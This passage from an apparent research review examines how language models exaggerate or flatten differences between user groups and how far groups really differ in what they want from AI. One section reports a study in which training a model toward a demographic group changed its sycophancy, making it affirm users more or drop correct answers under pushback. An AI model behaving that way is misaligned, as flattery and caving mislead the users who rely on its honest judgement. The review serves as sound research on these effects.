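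Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, which is fairly reassuring for comparisons between demographic groups. If inconsistent people are spread evenly across groups, they obscure gaps more than they create them. Inconsistency may differ between novices and experts, however, because a beginner choosing between two technical answers may well be guessing. A developer could check for this by showing each person a few pairs twice. Wu and Bodhwani note that repeated observations separate disagreement between people from change within a person.

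### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

Social scientists disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. Many methodologists require scalar invariance for comparing groups' averages, but surveys seldom meet this requirement, especially when they cover many countries. Applying it strictly would rule out many of the comparisons researchers want to make with such surveys.

In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that measures often fail the tests for arithmetic reasons, not because groups understand the items differently. On a bounded scale, answers have little room to vary when a group's average is near one end, and this changes how strongly the items correlate. Suppose 95% of a group choose the detailed answer in one pair and 80% in another. The correlation between the two choices can't exceed 0.46, even if everyone reads both pairs in the same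 way. In a group where both shares are 50%, it could reach 1. On this view, a real difference between groups can make a sound measure fail the tests.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models designed for ordered categories can handle answers near the end of a scale. They also reject the alternative of checking whether a measure correlates as expected with related things, such as a country's wealth, because comparing those correlations across countries already assumes that the measure is comparable. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stand by their argument and offer a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. The proof is a good reason not to read every failed test as a cultural misunderstanding, but it doesn't show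 that people understand the items in the same way.

Researchers also disagree about what a score represents. In a reflective model, an underlying preference causes the answers. In a formative model, the answers make up the score, as income and education might make up an index of social status. Welzel and colleagues treat measures of cultural values as formative, in which case the items needn't correlate in the same way everywhere. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel and colleagues haven't justified this choice and have ignored how hard it is to validate a formative measure.

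The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke go further and argue that a meaningful comparison doesn't require invariance. In their view, a survey can report an average difference even if the difference varies between items, just as a medical trial can report a drug's average effect even if the drug works better for some patients. Removing the items that vary may remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. They also object that every correction for non-invariance rests on an assumption the data can't settle, which is a more general form of the anchor problem. One method assumes that a few items have large DIF and the rest have none, while another assumes that many items have small DIF in both directions. With only a handful of items, both assumptions may fit the data, and the choice between them can change the estimated gap.

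Robitzsch and Lüdtke still require some evidence that items are equivalent, such as a good translation, and they accept DIF tests as a way to find items that need a closer look. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* instead treats invariance as a claim about causes. If group membership affects an answer other than through the preference itself, researchers should try to find out how.

Much of this matters less for a preference profile that only reports what people chose. "On these twelve pairs, novices chose the detailed answer 14 points more often than experts" is meaningful whether or not the pairs are invariant. "Novices like detail more" is a claim about an underlying preference, so it needs evidence that the pairs work the same way in both groups. Profiles mined from logs depend more on such evidence, because thanking a chatbot is at best a sign of liking its answer. None of the critics of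 invariance testing argues that such signs must mean the same thing in every group.

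## How language models widen gaps when they describe groups

Even if conversation logs perfectly recorded what novices and experts like, the language model that turns those logs into a profile could exaggerate the differences. In GPA, this could happen when the model compares minibatches of explanations, scores each difference, or writes responses for the group. Most of the published evidence is about models that estimate a group's views or answer as one of its members, with much less about models that compare two batches of text.

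Language models can exaggerate the difference between groups' averages, or flatten each group by making its members seem more alike. Suppose novices rate detailed answers 5.0 on average and experts 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A model that exaggerates might put the averages at 5.4 and 4.2, which widens the gap from 0.4 to 1.2 standard deviations. A model that flattens might get the averages right but halve the standard deviation, which widens the gap to 0.8 standard deviations. Both errors make the groups appear to overlap less than they do.

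### Finding and scoring differences

Mondal and colleagues ask the model for the aspects on which two groups differ, which presupposes that the groups do differ. This wording could plausibly produce more or larger differences than a neutral question would. A developer could easily test this by giving the model the same batches with both wordings.

The model may also draw on what it already associates with each group. Before presenting any data, Mondal and colleagues suggest that novices in education may want real-world analogies, and that Japanese audiences may prefer stories about family bonding while American ones favour individualistic themes. A model trained on text from across the internet has met the same generalisations. The US–China rubrics describe "Eastern" users, so the model evidently knew or guessed where the batches came from. One test would be to swap the labels, so that the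 novices' explanations appear under the heading "experts". If the reported differences followed the labels instead of the texts, they would be coming from the model's associations. (Mondal and colleagues shuffled the expertise labels at random, which is a different test that a later section covers.)

The scoring step requires a judgement of size, and there is better evidence that models get this wrong. Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, on topics such as health insurance and defence spending. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale, usually of seven points. Survey respondents and six language models placed each party on the same scale.

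Jeoung and colleagues then estimated γ, Bordalo and colleagues' measure of exaggeration, which is 0 when an estimate is accurate. γ averaged 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro. The other three models were between 0.59 and 0.86. At these averages, people nearly doubled the gap between the parties, GPT-4 nearly tripled it, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro more than quadrupled it.

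These averages are rough. The standard deviation of γ was 1.16 for people and 0.71 for GPT-4, so with only ten questions, the difference between GPT-4 and people could easily be due to chance. The difference between Gemini and people is harder to explain by chance. Some of the apparent exaggeration may again reflect the parties' platforms, but they could affect the human estimates too.

The pattern was weaker on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about values like fairness, loyalty and authority. Jeoung and colleagues had answers from 919 people. Five models had a positive γ, from 0.02 for Llama 2 70B to 0.90 for Qwen2.5 72B. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which underestimated Republicans' scores on authority, loyalty and purity. Its γ averaged −0.33, which would shrink the gap to about a third of its real size, but the standard deviation was 2.18, so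 even the direction is uncertain.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried prompts meant to reduce the bias, and measured the effect with κ. To calculate κ, they took the scale point that most distinguished Republicans in the model's answers, divided its frequency for Republicans by its frequency for Democrats, and then divided the result by the share of real Republicans who chose it. On the election questions, κ for GPT-4 fell from 115 to 27 when the prompt began by describing the bias, to 33 when the prompt asked for reasons, and to 25 when the model revised its first answer after reading the description. The voters' own answers gave a κ of 18. For Llama 3 8B, describing the bias instead raised κ from 11 to 17.

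A developer could easily add such a warning to a scoring prompt. The benefit is less clear, because κ depends on a ratio and can change a lot when one rare answer becomes slightly less rare. A large fall in κ therefore doesn't show that the gap between the averages narrowed by a similar amount.

GPA's scoring model also has the advantage of using explanations from real users, while the models in this study had to recall what Democrats and Republicans think. Those explanations may reduce exaggeration, but the results from politics can't show whether they do.

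### Writing and answering as a member of a group

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed two criteria for caricature. Individuation means that text written as a particular persona can be told apart from text written as an unspecified person. Exaggeration means that the text dwells on the persona's defining characteristics at the expense of the topic. The researchers had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, with 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

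To measure individuation, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a classifier to separate a persona's texts from those of "a person" on the same topic, and tested it on the fifth of the texts they had held back from training. For every persona, the classifier's average accuracy was above the 50% expected from guessing, and in the interviews it was above 95%.

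Exaggeration requires two reference sets, one in which "a person" discusses the topic and one in which the persona writes with no topic given. Cheng and colleagues used the log-odds method from *Fightin' Words* to find the words that distinguish the two sets. Those words define a direction $V$ that runs from the topic towards the persona. The score for a persona $p$ on a topic $t$ is

$$\frac{\cos(S_{p,t}, V) - \cos(S_{t}, V)}{\cos(S_{p}, V) - \cos(S_{t}, V)}$$

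where $S_{p,t}$ is the text under test, $S_t$ and $S_p$ are the topic-only and persona-only texts, and the cosine measures how closely a text lines up with $V$. A score of 0 means the text is no more about the persona than an ordinary comment on the topic. A score of 1 means it is as much about the persona as a text with no topic at all.

In the forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. In the interviews, the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five. For example, when GPT-4 wrote as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, it wrote mainly about identity. The "man" and "woman" personas scored low.

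Cheng and colleagues found more caricature with general topics, such as health or relationships, than with specific ones, and caricature scores fell steadily as they made a health topic more specific. This is somewhat reassuring about GPA, which generates a separate rubric for each intent, because a request to fix a particular bug leaves less room for a caricature of a novice than a request to talk about computers.

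The method uses no human data, so it can't show how much real people's comments would differ. It also misses some stereotypes. For example, GPT-4's "woman" persona got a low score despite an enthusiastic comment about her new vacuum cleaner.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared models' answers with those of real people. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent's demographics and told the model to predict that person's answer from the profile alone.

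Sonnet's median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the human gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. In 28% of comparisons on the world survey, people's answers differed by 10 points or less while Sonnet's differed by at least 25. In the most striking case, human answers about whether the government should provide for people differed by less than 5 points across education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74.

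Some of this inflation probably comes from the model's small samples. Chen and colleagues took the human figures from tens of thousands of respondents but the model's from about 100 simulated respondents per question, split among the groups. Suppose half of the simulated respondents chose some answer regardless of their politics. Among seven political categories of about 14 respondents each, the highest and lowest shares would still differ by about 36 points on average by chance. The models' answers probably vary less within a group than this example assumes, which would reduce the effect, but the median ratios are still likely to be too high. A 74-point gap across education levels is far too large to be due to chance.

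Their other main measure is the share of variation in answers that group membership explains. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. This measure rises both when models exaggerate differences between groups and when they flatten differences within them. If two groups' averages stay the same and the spread within each halves, a share of 1% rises to nearly 4%. Larger models did no better, and Sonnet had a higher figure than Haiku.

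A table of how people with given demographics usually answer also predicted individuals' answers at least as well as any of the models did. On the world survey with the single-answer prompt, the table was 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate. If a developer can count what each group's members chose, a model's description of the group is a poor substitute for those counts.

### Exaggeration and flattening in seven models

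In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured exaggeration and flattening separately. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and had seven models answer 55 of its questions for each one. In the first condition, the model received no information about the person. In the second, it received a profile giving the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation of up to five turns in which a simulated user with that profile sought career or investment advice.

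Their measure of fit is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over everyone. For flattening, they calculated a centre for each demographic group, made up of the median answer to each question. They then counted how often the model's answers were closer to that centre than the person's real answers were. When they used the answers of another random member of the group instead of a model's, this happened about 50% of the time. The last three columns compare the models with people, so that 1 means the same spread or the same distance:

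| Model | Fit without and with profile | Answers closer to group centre | Spread within groups | Distance between groups | Distance with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 / 0.49 | 28% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 / 0.61 | 55% | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 / 0.55 | 69% | 0.49 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 / 0.61 | 67% | 1.04 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
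| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 80% | 0.57 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 / 0.62 | 83% | 0.57 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 81% | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

(The percentages and the spread are for the profile condition.)

Profiles improved the fit of five models, though only slightly for GPT-5.1. Six models' answers varied less within groups than people's do. Exaggeration of the differences between groups was less consistent, as four models clearly increased the distance, by 40% to 77%, but Llama 3.1 8B halved it.

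GPT-5.1 kept the groups about as far apart as they really are but nearly halved the variation within them, while QwQ preserved that variation but exaggerated the distance between groups. The distance ratios may be slightly low because people's answers vary more than simulated ones, so chance adds more to the measured distance between groups of people than between simulated groups.

Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the pull towards the centre depended on demographics, because a model that gave everyone the same moderate answers would also be close to every group's centre. They randomly reassigned the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For five models, the rate with the real labels was higher than at least 95% of the random ones on all six attributes, so those models were moving towards the centre of the person's own group. The result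 was significant on three attributes for Qwen2.5 7B and on one for Llama 3.1 8B. The test shows that the labels matter, but it doesn't measure how much of the 81% for GPT-5.1 is due to them.

A high rate isn't necessarily a mistake either. If you know only someone's demographics, the guess with the smallest expected error is close to what similar people usually answer, so an ideal forecaster would have a rate near 100%. The guess becomes a problem when a system treats it as the user's own view.

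When the models received a conversation instead of a profile, the average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and the distance between groups fell for every model. Zhong and colleagues conclude that dialogue preserves more of a person's individuality. They found a similar shift away from the group centre in three of four models when they used 80 real conversations from PRISM.

The fit figures make this less convincing. GPT-5.1's fit was 0.54 with the career conversations and 0.57 with the investment ones, both lower than with no information about the user. Its answers moved away from the group's centre without moving closer to the person. A chat about career options may not reveal much about someone's views on religion or immigration.

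GPA-CT falls between the two conditions because the model sees both the user's conversation and a compact set of rules for the group. These experiments suggest that the rules are more likely than the conversation to cause stereotyped responses, but none of them tested a rubric.

### Models that make groups look alike

Other recent studies found that models understate differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) examines models that answer surveys on behalf of real panel members, with the members' recorded demographics in the prompt. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups.

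*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an even weaker effect. With natural prompts, replacing the whole demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and the answers did not reliably move towards the new group's real views. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated answers came close to survey averages but varied less than people's answers. The relationship between a simulated respondent's characteristics and answers often differed from the relationship in real people, and sometimes had the opposite sign.

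The evidence from simulated experiments is also mixed. When models replicate human experiments, the effects are larger on average than in the originals, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). But one large study found that the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Jeoung and colleagues asked about a party as a whole, and Chen and colleagues told the model to rely only on the profile. Both prompts gave the model little besides the group label to use, whereas a label mentioned in passing may have little effect. GPA's comparison step resembles those two prompts because its task is about the difference between the groups, so it seems more likely to exaggerate differences than to flatten them. That is a guess, and the safer conclusion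 for a developer is that a model could err in either direction and that the error needs measuring for the groups in question.

### Training a model towards a group

Training can make a model underrepresent disagreement within a group, even when the training data capture it. According to *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), when members of a group disagree about which response is better, standard methods shift the model towards the dominant preference and neglect the minority. The paper proposes training the model first to match the distribution of beliefs in the group, and then to write a response that fits a given belief.

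In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied what else changes when a model is adapted to a group. They adapted four small models to 13 American demographic groups, using survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For each question, the preferred reply argued for the group's most popular answer and the rejected reply argued for any other answer. As in GPA, they trained only on differences, dropping questions on which all the groups in a comparison had the same most popular answer. A 52% majority and a 95% majority also produced the same kind of training pair.

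They compared a persona in the prompt with two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred replies, while direct preference optimisation also uses the rejected ones. On new questions where the groups' favourite answers differed, the models chose as follows:

| Method | Chose own group's favourite | Chose another group's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
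| Persona in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning made both the group's own favourite answer and the other group's favourite more common, to varying degrees. Direct preference optimisation made the group's own favourite even more common and pushed the other group's favourite about one point below where it started, so it separated the groups' models more. This doesn't show exaggeration, because the comparison leaves out how often real members of each group choose each answer.

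Zhao and colleagues then tested the models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, on prompts that gave no hint of the user's demographics. One test used 200 forum posts by people the forum judged to have behaved badly. After preference optimisation towards Democrats, three of the four models affirmed the posters more than the original models did, while after optimisation towards Republicans, all four affirmed them less. How readily models abandoned a correct answer under pushback also varied with the group they were trained towards.

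The training data were survey answers about public issues and didn't record how much Democrats or Republicans want a chatbot to affirm them, yet the models trained for each group treat users differently. GPA-FT could similarly produce gaps in behaviour that aren't in its rubrics. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once, and none was larger than 8 billion parameters, so the exact pattern may not carry over to larger systems. They suggest repeating the training with respondents divided into groups at random, which would show how much such training changes behaviour even when the groups don't differ.

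### How contrastive pairs could widen a gap

GPA-FT may widen gaps more than this, because a rubric decides what goes into the pairs. Take a rubric that lists step-by-step guidance for novices and brief answers for experts, when 60% of novices really prefer the step-by-step version. An LLM writes the missing half of each pair, using the experts' rubric for a worse response and the novices' rubric for a better one. Assuming that the LLM follows the rubrics, there are four possible pairs:

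| Logged response | Novice's reaction | Better response in the pair | Worse response in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | Liked | Step-by-step | Brief |
| Brief | Liked | Brief | Brief |
| Step-by-step | Disliked | Step-by-step | Step-by-step |
| Brief | Disliked | Step-by-step | Brief |

A novice who thanked the assistant for a brief answer contributes a pair of brief responses, and one who complained about a long explanation contributes a pair of long ones. The 40% of novices who prefer brief answers therefore never produce a pair in which a brief answer beats a step-by-step one, and the step-by-step response wins whenever a pair contains both kinds.

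This matters because of how the training uses the pairs. Mondal and colleagues give the probability that response $A$ beats response $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{f(A)}}{e^{f(A)} + e^{f(B)}}$$

where $f$ is a score that the model learns. If $A$ wins a share $p$ of the pairs, the best-fitting difference in scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 0 when users are evenly split and about 0.4 when 60% prefer $A$. When $A$ always wins, no finite difference is large enough, and the training keeps increasing it until something else stops it, such as the number of steps.

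The rubric's pairs therefore all favor step-by-step guidance, whether 90%, 60% or 50% of novices prefer it. If the rubric entry arose by chance, pairs that recorded novices' real choices would leave the model roughly unchanged, but the rubric's pairs would still train it to avoid brief answers.

Training on pairs of real choices would not keep a model's behaviour in proportion to a group's preferences either. Direct preference optimisation has a setting, β, that controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. In theory, if a share $p$ of the group prefers $A$ to $B$, training multiplies the odds of giving $A$ instead of $B$ by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. With the common choice of β = 0.1, a 60% majority for step-by-step guidance would raise how often the model gives it from 50% to 98%. Real training usually stops well short of this, but some of the widening in GPA-FT would occur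 with any rubric, or without one. The contrastive pairs make the biggest difference where the real gap is small or absent.

An experiment could separate the two effects. From the same conversations, a developer would train three pairs of models for novices and experts:

- one with the worse responses written from the other group's rubric, as in GPA-FT;
- one with responses that real users had compared directly, so that the pairs preserve the minority's choices;
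- one made like GPA-FT but with users assigned to the two groups at random, and rubrics extracted for those random groups.

All the models would answer the same new requests, and people who didn't know which model wrote each answer would record how often each feature appeared. Suppose the GPA-FT models differed by 70 points in their use of step-by-step guidance, and the models trained on real choices differed by 30. The contrastive pairs, or the rubrics behind them, would account for the other 40 points. A large difference between the models for the random groups would show that the procedure can create a gap where there was none. If GPA-FT returned empty rubrics for the random groups, as it is supposed to, there would be no pairs to train on and this concern would not apply.

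Users might still want a wide gap in responses. To test this, the experiment would need a last step in which new novices and experts choose between responses from the GPA-FT models and responses from the models trained on real choices, without knowing which is which.

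## How far user groups differ in what they want from AI

A profile that treats novices and experts very differently may be accurate if the two groups really do want very different things from AI. We can't measure that difference from a mined profile, because mining selects features on which the groups differ. Better evidence comes from studies that fixed their features or questions before comparing groups. Few such studies exist, and most compare demographic groups instead of novices and experts.

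### Preferences found without group labels

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for listing the preferences in a dataset without looking for group differences. For each pair of responses, the researchers turn both responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in any one pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it predicts the feature's values on 300 other pairs.

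The method lists features without using anyone's choices, so a feature can't get onto the list because two groups happened to differ on it. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The features improve on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a specially trained model does, so some preferences are missing from the list. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, including coding questions, so their results don't show how programmers differ.

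To see which preferences vary from person to person, they used Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough for a rough estimate of that person's own preferences. For annotator $a$ and feature $j$, the log-odds of choosing the first response are

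$$\alpha + \beta_{ja} z_j + \gamma \ell$$

where $z_j$ is how much more of the feature the first response has, in standard deviations, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. The effects $\beta_{ja}$ follow a normal distribution across annotators, and its standard deviation measures how much people disagree about the feature. The estimate allows for the noise in each person's data, so random choices shouldn't count as disagreement.

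| Feature | Average effect | Spread between annotators | Annotators who go against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Unstructured prose without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
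| Emotions and psychological well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

(Movva and colleagues give the 18%. The other percentages follow from the same normal distribution.)

Annotators differ most, by far, over whether a response uses paragraphs or lists. If two responses are otherwise equal and one is a standard deviation more prose-like, the average annotator picks it 41% of the time. That rises to 51% for an annotator whose liking for prose is one standard deviation above average, and falls to 31% for one a standard deviation below. For emotional content, a one-standard-deviation difference between annotators changes the figure by only 2 points. Hardly anyone has a strong preference about emotional content, so the 40% who go against the average there disagree only slightly with the rest.

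Movva and colleagues then tested whether a person's taste in formatting helps predict their choices. They estimated how prose affected each person's choices in up to 16 conversations and used the estimate to predict that person's choices in the rest. This improved the AUC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1, by up to 1.1%. The gain is modest partly because many pairs don't differ in formatting. A group label is less informative about someone's taste than 16 of their own conversations, so adjusting this feature by group would probably improve predictions even less.

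### Small gaps with impressive p-values

In the appendix to the same paper, Movva and colleagues compared demographic groups. For each feature, they fitted one regression with the same effect for everybody and another in which the effect could differ by age, country, education, gender or politics. They then used a likelihood ratio test to check whether the second regression fitted better than would be expected by chance from its extra parameters. They multiplied each p-value by the number of features to correct for repeated testing.

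Seventeen of roughly 150 combinations of feature and grouping passed. Country and politics accounted for five each, education for four, gender for two and age for one. Preference for prose over lists varied with age, education and gender. Political groups differed most clearly on cultural and spiritual reflections. Among other things, people's liking for traditional, cautious choices varied by country.

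This is good evidence that some demographic gaps exist, but the count of 17 is probably too high. Also multiplying the p-values by the number of groupings would leave 11. The published regressions have no term for the individual annotator either, so they treat 67 choices by one person like choices by 67 people. Individuals vary most on prose, where this understates the variance of a group's average by a factor of about four. The three results about prose over lists probably wouldn't stay significant after correcting for this, but the political result on spiritual reflections should. The country results cover only English conversations, because Movva and colleagues dropped the roughly two-thirds of the dataset that is in other languages.

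The appendix gives p-values but not the sizes of the gaps, which can only be estimated roughly. About 79,000 of the comparisons are in English. If these were split equally between two groups, the standard error of the difference between their effects would be about $4/\sqrt{79{,}000}$, or 0.014. The p-value for gender and prose, 0.000005, corresponds to 4.6 standard errors. That implies a gap of about 0.065 in log-odds, or 1.6 percentage points in how often each gender picks the more prose-like response. With half as many comparisons, the gap would be 2.3 points. Even the smallest p-value in the appendix, about one in seven trillion, would correspond to a gap of only 2.6 points between two equal groups. Smaller groups could differ by more without producing a smaller p-value.

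### Countries and age groups

The strongest evidence on countries comes from a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, who recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the same five countries. Each participant read 20 everyday requests, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four short answers. In most cases, two of the answers leaned towards opposite ends of one of two value scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. The third answer was balanced, and the fourth was a model's default reply.

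The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified these two scales as the main ways in which values vary in the World Values Survey. If national values carried over to everyday chatbot use, countries should have differed on them. Zhang and colleagues found that the scales did not account for significant variation between countries, but that people within every country varied widely. Most people scored near the middle, though a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values.

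Some of the variation within countries must be noise. Each person saw about seven requests for each scale, and someone picking at random among the three scored answers would typically score 0.16 away from the midpoint of a 0-to-1 scale. The finding about countries is more reliable because each national average draws on thousands of people. However, it doesn't cover China, and participants judged answers to other people's requests.

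*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) has the largest sample for comparing age groups. Prolific, the authors' employer, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once and said which was better. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

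Ranks make these gaps look bigger than they are. Petrova and colleagues report that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in how often a model wins can move it several places. Chance alone could also shift the ranks, since each model had only about 570 comparisons in each age group. But if chance were the explanation, ranks should have moved more among the ethnic groups, most of which were smaller. They did not, so the age effect is probably real. Its cause is less clear, and part of the gap may exist because people of different ages brought different topics to the models.

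*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), an older dataset, is less useful for comparing groups than its variety of participants suggests. It contains 68,371 ratings of model responses, but they come from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, and the median participant held only six conversations. If 100 people came from each of two regions, the difference between the shares favouring a feature would have a standard error of about 7 points, so only gaps of about 14 points or more would be statistically significant.

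Its responses may also be too similar to reveal some differences between groups. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 models in the usual way, and on average only 15% of these sets included one with traditional values. When they asked for four responses that represent diverse values, 60% did. If a religious user and a secular user both choose among four secular answers, their choices can't show that they wanted different ones. Such data makes groups look more alike than they are, which is the opposite of what contrast mining does. Community Alignment avoids much of this problem because Zhang and colleagues generated its responses by asking for diverse values.

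### Agreement within and between groups

Two groups might give the same average rating but disagree about which responses deserve high ratings. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, look for this by comparing how much members of a group agree with each other and with outsiders. They score perfect agreement as 1 and the level expected by chance as 0, then divide agreement within the group by agreement across groups. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as they agree with each other.

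To test the ratios, they shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and counted how often a random group gave a result at least as extreme. They kept each person's ratings together, which prevents many ratings from a few people from counting as independent evidence.

The analysis used two datasets. In one, 104 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 4,309 people from eight world regions judged whether social media comments were offensive. Both datasets record judgements about harm rather than preferences between answers, but they show how far demographic groups differ on subjective questions about text.

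| Group | Agreement within | Agreement across | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Safety: women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Safety: White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26* |
| Offensiveness: women | 0.110 | 0.108 | 1.02 |
| Offensiveness: aged 18–30 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 1.07* |
| Offensiveness: North Americans | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31* |
| Offensiveness: sub-Saharan Africans | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36* |

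(An asterisk marks a ratio that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.)

The ratio of 1.31 for North Americans compares two low levels of agreement. Two North Americans agree only slightly more than chance would produce, and a North American and someone from elsewhere agree almost as much. The ratios for men and for women were not significant in either dataset. Age made no significant difference for safety and little difference for offensiveness.

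Prabhakaran and colleagues also rank ways of dividing people, such as by age or by region and age together, according to the largest ratio among the resulting groups, so the winner's curse applies here too. The largest ratio, 2.23, comes from 104 East Asian raters over 50, and the second largest, 2.17, comes from 41 raters whose gender was neither male nor female. Wu and Bodhwani warn that finer groups can reveal real differences but base each estimate on fewer people.

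### How much demographics explain

Another common measure is the share of variance in people's answers that demographics explain. In 2024, Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier found that demographic, social and behavioural variables together explained less than 10% of the variance in subjective judgements about text in existing datasets. Researchers often cite this result as evidence that demographics hardly matter.

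A small share of variance can hide a noticeable gap, though. When two groups are equally large and a choice splits evenly overall, the share of variance that membership explains is the square of the gap:

$$R^2 = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions of each group making the choice. A gap of 10 points explains 1% of the variance, and one of 30 points explains 9%. If 60% of novices and 40% of experts favour step-by-step guidance, expertise explains only 4% of the variance in that preference, yet a developer might well want to act on it.

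Hu and Collier's figure covers many variables, so the gap on any one of them is usually much smaller than 30 points. If ten unrelated two-way splits together explained 5% of the variance, in equal parts, each would explain 0.5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 7 points.

Later work mostly supports their conclusion. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that gender had no significant effect on how people labelled tweets after controlling for differences between the tweets. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues reported in 2025 that giving a language model annotators' demographics during training improved its predictions of their judgements. Most of the improvement came from the model learning to recognise particular annotators by their combination of attributes, and little came from patterns shared across a group.

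People's tastes can differ a great deal even when the usual demographic labels predict little of the difference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared stories from models that reason before answering with stories from models that don't. In 12 of 18 comparisons, differences between readers accounted for more of the variation in votes than differences between pairs of stories.

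### Where differences are large

Some groups differ greatly on some questions. In 2017, the Pew Research Center found an average gap of 36 percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on ten questions about political values. Pew had asked the same questions since 1994, when the average gap was 15 points, so it did not choose them because the parties later diverged on them. A chatbot that argues for one side of such an issue will probably please one party much more than the other.

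Countries can differ even more. In a 2018 Pew report, the share of people who called religion very important in their lives ranged from 98% in Ethiopia to 3% in China. Those are the extremes among more than 100 countries, so they are poor evidence of how much a typical pair differs, but no statistical correction would remove a gap that large.

Researchers disagree about how typical such gaps are. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nations are powerful cultural units. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) studied 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, scoring how closely each person's answers to several dozen questions about values and opinions matched those of ten language models. For most models, country alone explained 15%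 to 22% of the variation in this score, about as much as 15 demographic variables together. If country explains 20%, the average scores of two randomly chosen countries would typically differ by about 0.7 standard deviations.

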